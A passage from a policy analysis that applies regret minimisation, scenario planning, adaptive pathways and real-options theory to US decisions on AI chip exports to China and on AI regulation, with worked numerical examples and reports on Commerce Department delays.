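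The list of scenarios matters just as much. If someone adds a scenario in which turning down this batch does lasting damage of 50, the regret from waiting in that scenario is 54 and the government should sell now, however far-fetched the scenario is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) raises a related problem in the climate work, some of which assumed that one of six well-known models was correct. That assumption is unjustified because all six may be wrong.

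Finally, minimising regret can favour a split. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the data leave enough unsettled, every rule that minimises the largest regret sometimes makes its recommendation at random. A government can hardly decide an export licence at random, but it can sell part of the batch. Selling one eleventh now and holding back the rest reduces the largest regret from 4 to about 3.6. At a probability of 15%, this is worth slightly less on average than holding back the whole batch, but it limits the regret if the government has misjudged the odds.

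### Eight worlds

Policymakers can describe several possible futures and ask what they would do in each, without assigning probabilities. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman did this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They describe eight worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning powerful but uneven and limited; whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs; and whether China is racing to the frontier.

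| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them, at every layer of the supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute; nothing specific on exports |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has a viable alternative to American compute; otherwise still a way to buy time |
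| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering the spread of American systems abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Share infrastructure with partners, keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Controls help less, and in extreme cases may backfire |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific; make American and allied systems the default abroad |

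Chip controls are most valuable in world 1 and least valuable in world 7, although China is racing in both. Two people who agree entirely about China's intentions can therefore disagree about the controls because one expects superintelligence and the other doesn't.

Sullivan and Feldman propose that the government pick the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds where the country is most exposed. Hedging includes asking which policies work in several worlds, which "can be reversed if the predicted future shifts", and which would do damage if the prediction proved false.

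Selling the H200 makes sense for a government that thinks it is in world 7. If it later finds itself in world 1, it can cancel the licences but cannot recover the chips already delivered. A government that refuses to sell because it thinks it is in world 1 can more easily change course if it later finds itself in world 7, though the buyers may have gone elsewhere by then. Refusing therefore does better on the reversibility test than selling, and selling in small instalments falls somewhere between them.

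The test does not determine how much to give up for reversibility. If world 7 is ten times as likely as world 1, the lost sales could matter more. Sullivan and Feldman accept this and want officials to think in probabilities, so their framework organises the disagreement about odds without removing it. The framework also has no dates, so superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 belong to the same world, even though chips sold in 2026 would still be running in 2028 and would be scrap by 2045. Sullivan and Feldman also acknowledge that the worlds are not fixed in advance, because export controls affect how hard it is to catch up.

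### Trying a policy in many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, replaces a handful of scenarios with hundreds or thousands. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early application to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of how people adopt energy technologies, generated 1,611 plausible combinations of its uncertain inputs, and compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and both together. They looked for the policy with small regret across all of the combinations, and for the conditions that made each policy fail. Using both policies could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technologies either got cheaper with scale or spread as people learned by using them.

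A very small version works for the licence example. The chance of transformative AI coming soon can be 5%, 15%, 25% or 35%, and a late sale can gain 2, 4 or 6, which makes twelve futures. The table shows how much worse each choice is, in expectation, than the better of the two.

| Chance of transformative AI soon | Loss from selling now | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.8 to 5.6 |
| 15% | 0 to 2.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
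| 25% | 4.0 to 7.0 | 0 |
| 35% | 8.8 to 11.4 | 0 |

If the government will accept a loss of 2 or less, waiting is good enough in ten of the twelve futures, and selling now is good enough in five. Waiting fails only when the danger is remote and the market is also disappearing. The analyst then looks for a hedge against that case, which here might be a small early sale to keep the customer. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of these planning methods, includes this step in its outline of the procedure.

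Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that the method avoids probabilities. Counting futures treats each one as equally likely, and the analyst decides how many of each sort to include. Adding futures with a chance of 1%, 2% and 3% to the table makes waiting good enough in only 10 of 21 futures, while selling now is good enough in 14. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the option that is best in the most futures.

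An older measure of robustness, from Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta in 1972, is closer to the idea of keeping options open. It is the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that a government can still reach after its first decision. If officials listed ten acceptable positions for 2030, and selling left four of them reachable while refusing left seven, selling would score 0.4 and refusing 0.7. This measure also implicitly assumes equal odds, since a government would calculate the same score if it thought every outcome on the list equally likely.

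### Agreeing on the signs beforehand

All these methods can end in a single decision that officials do not revisit. Adaptive pathways, which Dutch researchers developed for flood and water planning, instead set out a first step, several possible later steps, and signs for when the government should move from one to the next. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how to choose the signs. The planner works out when the present policy will stop meeting its aim and subtracts the time the next measure takes to work. This gives the last date for a decision, and the sign has to appear before then.

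Each compute control therefore has its own deadline. Suppose Chinese firms are on course to make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all their AI processors by 2031. A ban on chipmaking tools that takes four years to reduce their output has to begin by 2027. A ban on finished chips, which takes a year or two to affect new models, can wait until 2029 or 2030. If a sign appears in 2028, a government still has time to ban finished chips, but it is too late for the tool ban.

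Several signs would suit compute policy, and someone already measures most of them, at least roughly.

| Sign | Who measures it now | What it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress inside the leading companies | The companies themselves; METR at Anthropic | Stop undelivered chips and restrict large-scale renting |
| Time that rivals need to match a new model | Independent testers, for released models only | Tighten or loosen chip controls |
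| China's output and yield of HBM | Epoch AI and the trade press, by estimate | Bring forward a decision on tools |
| Licensed chips delivered, and who uses them | BIS and the sellers for deliveries; nobody reliably for use | Hold back the next instalment |
| How long lithography machines run without foreign servicing | ASML and the fabs, privately | Restrict servicing, or drop the idea |
| Orders and prices for Nvidia chips in China | Nvidia and the trade press | Sell sooner, if the market is vanishing |

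Haasnoot and colleagues judge a sign by whether it is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can act. METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic does poorly on several of these criteria. It is imprecise, it reached the public late, and it has no formal link to export licensing. Anthropic also withheld most of the best evidence. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* recommends that the plan itself specify who should monitor what, when and for whom. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI companies' safety policies, which control each company's releases but lack outside signs and responses agreed in advance.

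In the licence example, waiting beats selling now only if the warning catches at least 61% of real dangers, assuming it gives no false alarms. If one harmless case in ten also sets it off, it has to catch at least 68%.

Signs about causes usually appear earlier than signs about results, but results are more convincing. CXMT's memory yields may show a change long before China's output of AI chips does, but a minister is more likely to act on chip output. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest using both kinds of sign, preparing when a sign is weak and acting when it is strong. When evidence of faster sea-level rise appeared, the Dutch flood-protection programme first commissioned research and left its construction plans unchanged. The equivalent here would be to open talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments when yields begin to rise, so that a joint ban on tools is ready if chip output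 also rises.

Unlike the other methods, a plan with triggers allows people to agree on a policy even if they disagree about the probabilities. An official who expects advanced AI in 2050 gives up little by promising to halt chip sales if progress doubles, because they don't expect that to happen. A colleague who expects it in 2028 can accept small sales in the meantime, believing that the halt will come soon. They would still have to agree on how many chips can be sold before the trigger is met, and the colleague has good reason to insist on a low number.

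## Where does the comparison with an option fail?

An investor who pays $3 for an option on a share can let the option lapse if the share does badly and lose only the $3. A government that withholds a chip licence to keep its choices open is only partly in the same position.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, gives three conditions for a true option: a credible right, a limited loss and a real decision to take later. The conditions come from *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), in which Adner and Levinthal objected to managers calling every step-by-step investment an option. Option theory suits shares because the holder cannot affect the share's value and can look up its price at any time, which Adner and Levinthal call "wait and see". The theory fits less well when the holder's own actions change the outcome, which they call "act and see".

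Unlike holding a true option, setting compute policy changes some of the outcomes that policymakers are waiting to see. For example, American controls affect how fast China builds its own chip industry. The strategic harm from a million chips also has no market price. Some of the differences from a true option make waiting less valuable, and others make it more valuable.

### Who can take the right away?

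BIS has a strong legal right to stop a sale, but its right to allow one later is worth little without a willing buyer, as Beijing's limits on the H200 showed. A buyer's reluctance weakens the case for waiting only if that reluctance grows over time. If the buyer's government would admit 23% of the chips whether they came this year or next, the value of selling now in the licence example would fall to 0.6 and the value of waiting to 1.2, so waiting would still be better.

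A rival supplier is a bigger problem. If the government waits and an ally's company fills the order with equally good chips, the government loses the sale and suffers the harm anyway. At a 15% chance of transformative AI coming soon, that outcome is worth −7.5. Selling now is better than waiting if the chance of a rival stepping in is above about 21%. If the only risk is that the buyer loses interest, the chance of that has to be above 51%.

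This weakens the case for waiting, and it does so more for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have already taken orders that American firms had to refuse, while Chinese makers of AI chips are short of memory and can't fill most of the orders that Nvidia loses.

A legislature can also take this right away from officials. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports in November. If an official puts off a sale until next year, Congress may have banned it by then.

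### When a rival can move first

The 21% figure depends on treating the rival's decision as a matter of chance, but in practice each supplier watches the other. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) models two investors who can each pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to enter the same market. One example is two shopkeepers considering opening on the same street. The income from a shop there varies randomly, like the value of McDonald and Siegel's canal.

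The model works backwards from the second shopkeeper to open, who has no rival left who could open first and so can wait for the usual option threshold. The first cannot wait for the ideal time, because if either shopkeeper planned to open then, the other would open just before. This pushes the first opening earlier, until being first is worth no more than being second, and one of them opens at that point.

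Suppose a shop costs $100,000, the interest rate is 4%, and income has no upward trend but typically swings by 20% a year. A second shop would halve the first one's income.

| Shopkeeper | Opens when a lone shop would earn |
|---|---|
| Ignores the value of waiting | $4,000 a year |
| Has no rival | $8,000 |
| First of two rivals | about $5,300 |
| Second of two rivals | $16,000 |

The threat of a rival removes about two-thirds of the extra income that a lone shopkeeper would wait for. Greater uncertainty still delays opening in this example. If the typical swing is 40%, the first of the two rivals opens at about $9,100.

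Greater uncertainty can make the first shop open sooner if a second shop would help it, perhaps by drawing more people to the street. The first shopkeeper then gains from the chance that demand will rise and attract a second shop. If uncertainty adds more to that gain than to the value of being second, someone opens sooner. Mason and Weeds calculate that in a calm market, with swings of about 2% a year, the second shop may need to raise the first one's income by only about 6% for this to happen. Greater uncertainty can also make two rivals switch between opening separately and opening together, which can bring the first opening forward.

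The chip trade is closer to the ordinary case, because Huawei's growth takes customers from Nvidia and moves developers to different software. This rivalry makes waiting less valuable, but uncertainty is still not a reason to hurry.

Mason and Weeds also find that the first investor moves earlier than is best for the two investors together, because it ignores the other's loss. Two allied governments that each fear losing a market to the other are in the same position. If they agree to hold back, they recover much of the value of waiting that they would lose through rivalry.

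Buyers can also act first. If a government waits to ban exports of chipmaking tools, foreign fabs have time to stockpile them, so the risk of acting too late weakens the case for delaying either a sale or a ban.

### Learning that comes only from acting

In the licence example, the government learns whether the chips are dangerous just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) calls this independent learning. Under dependent learning, the information comes only from going ahead. An oil company may have to drill a well off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which is a reason to do some drilling now. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common when the uncertainty is about environmental harm, because scientists can study that separately.

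They also ask how much development it takes to get the information. If a few exploratory wells reveal as much as a whole oil field, the company should drill only a few. The same applies to a government that can judge a buyer only by selling to it. In the licence example, the sale was worth 4.84 with a trial of one-tenth of the batch. It would be worth 3.8 if the trial had to be half the batch, and about 2.8 if it had to be nine-tenths.

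Gans (2024) applies the distinction to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a known benefit but may also cause a larger harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so full adoption is sure to reveal the harm and no adoption reveals nothing.

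The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period if full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, the possible damage is 50 per period, and both periods count equally. Its values are calculated from the model's payoffs because two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
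|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full | Full | About 71% |
| 22% | None | Full | About 44% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If society can abandon AI after adopting it, the chance to learn justifies adoption at a risk of up to 33%, compared with 20% when there is nothing to learn. The planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI will be safe in the second. If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one less cautious, and both adopt AI partially.

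In an earlier model, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) favoured delay because they assumed that evidence of harm arrives with time, regardless of how much people use AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and finds that it sometimes justifies slower adoption but never faster adoption.

Whether the comparison holds for chip exports depends on what a government can learn only from a sale. It learns how the buyer treats the licence conditions, whether officials can enforce them and, if the sale is large, whether Chinese companies buy less from Huawei. Evidence about when transformative AI will arrive has to come from AI developers, whether or not the government allows the sale.

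A small trial could provide information about buyers and enforcement. But to test whether exports keep China dependent, the exporting government would have to sell enough chips to affect Huawei's orders, and by then it would have accepted much of the risk it wanted to measure. It can also learn from an offer without delivering any chips, because the buyer's government has to reveal how many it will let in.

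Dependent learning is therefore a reason to sell a few chips early, but not a whole batch. Tewari finds something similar for companies: a pilot project is better than waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. If the government will learn about the danger anyway, selling a tenth of the batch now leaves it 0.26 worse off than waiting, so selling early is justified only if what it learns about the buyer is worth at least that much.

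### Will anyone take the later decision?

An option on a share expires on a fixed date, so its holder must decide by then. A company's research project usually has no such date. Adner and Levinthal point out that a failed experiment never proves that the project cannot succeed with more time, more money or a different market. Its managers can always ask for another year. Their goals also differ from those of the executives who are supposed to compare the project with others, so the decision to stop becomes a negotiation.

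Splitting an investment into small payments doesn't solve this. The loss stays limited only if the company is willing to stop paying, and Adner and Levinthal think that this requires strict rules, set in advance, about what counts as failure. But strict rules can end a project that missed its target and may have discovered something better. *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004), their reply to critics, insists that this is a real strategic trade-off that better management alone will not remove.

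A chip sales programme has the same weakness. No single report of diversion proves the whole programme has failed, and the companies that profit from it can argue that each warning is inconclusive.

Reports from November 2026 suggest that there was little political will. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle the chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and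 intelligence agencies. Review by other departments is supposed to bring new information into the decision, and such pressure makes that less likely.

A second case concerns companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites six unnamed sources, who said that President Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted, and nothing had happened by 11 November. After the third approval, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". A department spokesperson denied that the treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay, and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

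The department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the suspicions, to the Entity List on 23 November, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). This was about six months after the first reported approval, and by then the affair had become a public scandal.

This evidence suggests that a legal power to act overnight can go unused for months, even with the president's approval. It doesn't prove that BIS would refuse to revoke a licence, because it comes largely from anonymous sources and the Megaspeed case concerns suspected smuggling. But the risk of delay strengthens the case for waiting over selling now and relying on the power to stop later.

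It can also weaken that case, because a government that waits may give in later. Suppose officials in the licence example might learn that the chips are dangerous and approve the late sale anyway. If the chance of this is above about 39%, waiting is worth less than selling now, because the government would probably end up making a dangerous sale at a lower price.

If the probability of danger is 25% instead of 15%, selling now is worth −2.5. Waiting is worth 4.5 if officials are sure to refuse a dangerous sale, but its value is negative if the chance that they give in is above about 41%. In that case the government would do better to give up the option by banning the sale outright, because it is too likely to misuse it.

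Officials may also fail to reconsider a refusal. If the chance that they reconsider is only one half, waiting is worth 2.55, almost the same as selling now.

### The option argument in AI regulation

People have used the theory of options to argue both for delaying AI laws and for preparing to enforce them. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues for delay. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. Passing a law uses up that option, so the law's benefits should be large enough to make up for losing it. Rinehart adds that governments have tools to use while they wait. In the United States, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already relate to AI, and agencies can use their existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

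This argument is strongest when a mistaken law would be hard to repeal and the harm from waiting would be easy to repair. It also assumes the legislature will act when the evidence arrives. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). The same slowness that is likely to leave a bad law in place may also keep a good one from passing in time.

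Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but want them to prepare for it. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to oversee it will take years. If governments begin building it only when the danger is obvious, they will probably be too late.

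Their proposals include reports from AI developers to the government, protection for whistleblowers, testing of new models, stronger security at AI companies and better pay for government experts. They also want rules that agencies can update quickly. A 2024 California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

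The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to BIS, but the measure was abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The reports would have helped with export decisions by giving officials early information, which makes waiting more valuable.

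In Adner and Levinthal's terms, this plan addresses the condition that Rinehart takes for granted. Trained staff and working information channels make it more likely that someone can make the later decision, but they don't ensure that anyone will. BIS, for example, had the power to act against Megaspeed but did not use it for months.

Critics may object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, but they leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse. Readers of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) raised other problems. One argued that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence and so made it harder to build an expert staff there. Another thought the hardest part would be deciding when to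 use the option.

### Is almost unlimited spending justified?

Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort and political influence that governments should put into keeping their options open. Even if there is a 95% chance that a measure is wasted, they write, a 5% chance of some positive effect on such an important transition would justify it a thousand times over.

Whether a measure is worth funding depends on the size of its effect as well as its chance of working. Suppose a good transition to transformative AI would be worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and a measure has a 5% chance of raising the probability of a good transition by one in a thousand. The measure's expected value is then $5 billion. If it would raise the probability by only one in a million, its expected value is $5 million. Both measures have a 5% chance of "some positive impact", but only the first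 would justify a budget of $1 billion.

Spending also has diminishing returns, so the first hundred experts an agency hires will probably matter more than the next ten thousand. Political capital is scarcer than money, since a government that uses its influence to pass one bill has less left for another. Even a reliable forecast is worth only 2.6 to the government in the licence example.

The argument therefore supports spending much more than governments do now, but not spending almost without limit. Current budgets are so small that the difference between the two may not matter for some time. Winter and Bullock note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as the United States gives its equivalent, and they consider even the British figure far too low.

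### What flexibility costs everyone else

Rinehart concedes that companies see a regulator's option as regulatory uncertainty. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, models how such uncertainty can delay investment. A company in her model knows that a tax reform is coming but not what the new rate will be, so it keeps collecting projects, such as sites for new shops, and saves its cash instead of building. Once the government announces the rate, the company builds on many sites at once, and it builds more if the rate is lower.

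Stokey proves that uncertainty about the new rate always causes some pause in investment. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together, and it starts later if the reform is far off. It does not happen if the company knows the new rate in advance. The studies of real economies that Stokey reviews disagree about how large the effect of uncertainty is.

The model also assumes that the company's projects will still be available after the reform. If anyone could build on the same site, companies would race for it instead of waiting. This helps explain why uncertain export rules affect companies differently. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that owns its site can postpone an order until it knows which customers it may serve, but a Chinese fab that expects to lose access to foreign tools has to buy them now. Unpredictable policy can therefore slow investment that the United States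 wants while speeding up purchases it is trying to prevent.

Rule changes also hurt chip designers, as they hurt Nvidia over the H20. A company that expects them has less reason to design products around the current rule, including chips with security features that a later rule might make worthless. These harms weaken the case for a policy that officials can change at any moment.

Setting an end date does not remove the uncertainty. The measure that Congress was adding to the defence bill in December 2026 would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Because that is only a minimum, a Chinese developer cannot count on buying those chips in 2028 and still has reason to support Huawei. A developer that expects the ban to end can secure land and electricity for a data centre and wait.

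The ban would therefore do little to reassure Chinese buyers or to deter them from planning large data centres. It would mainly delay the sale until the chips were older. Nvidia was selling Blackwell's successor in the autumn of 2026, so by mid-2028 Blackwell might be about as far behind as the H200 is now. A later sale would then be less dangerous, but also less profitable.

### A loss with no limit

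The owner of a share option can lose no more than its price. The loss in the licence example is also limited, because the harm from the chips never exceeds 50. Some people fear something much worse, such as an AI system that nobody can control or that causes human extinction. After a disaster on that scale, a government might have no later decisions to make.

The larger the possible harm, the less risk a government should accept before it prefers waiting to selling now.

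| Harm if transformative AI comes soon | Selling now is better if the chance is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9% |
| 500 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Infinite | No chance is low enough |

A very large harm strengthens the case for waiting, as long as the harm is finite. If the harm is infinite, the option to sell later is worthless, because reassuring news could be wrong and even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs the gain from any sale. The government would have to refuse permanently, whatever it learned.

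Winter and Bullock reply to the infinite-harm argument that the benefits of AI might be unlimited too, for example if it prevented a nuclear war or a pandemic. Restrictions in democracies might also fail to make a disaster less likely, because authoritarian states would continue their research. With infinite quantities on both sides, we can't calculate which is larger. But Winter and Bullock's case for almost unlimited spending has a similar weakness, because they also multiply a small chance by an enormous stake without estimating how much difference each measure would make.

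Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They want governments to reopen decisions as evidence arrives, and to err on the side of caution when designing the rules because the harm could be close to existential.

Officials deciding on an export licence can usefully ask how much that sale changes the chance of disaster. If a disaster would do a million units of harm and the sale makes it more likely by one in a million, the expected harm is 1, which is much less than the gain of 10. If the sale makes it more likely by one in 10,000, the expected harm is 100. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but officials can at least argue about them, which would be pointless if they treated the harm as infinite.

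The scale of a harm also determines how a government can learn about it. Gans is concerned mainly with harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which a society can notice, survive and respond to. If a disaster would leave a government unable to respond, the government has to learn of the danger from evidence that appears beforehand.
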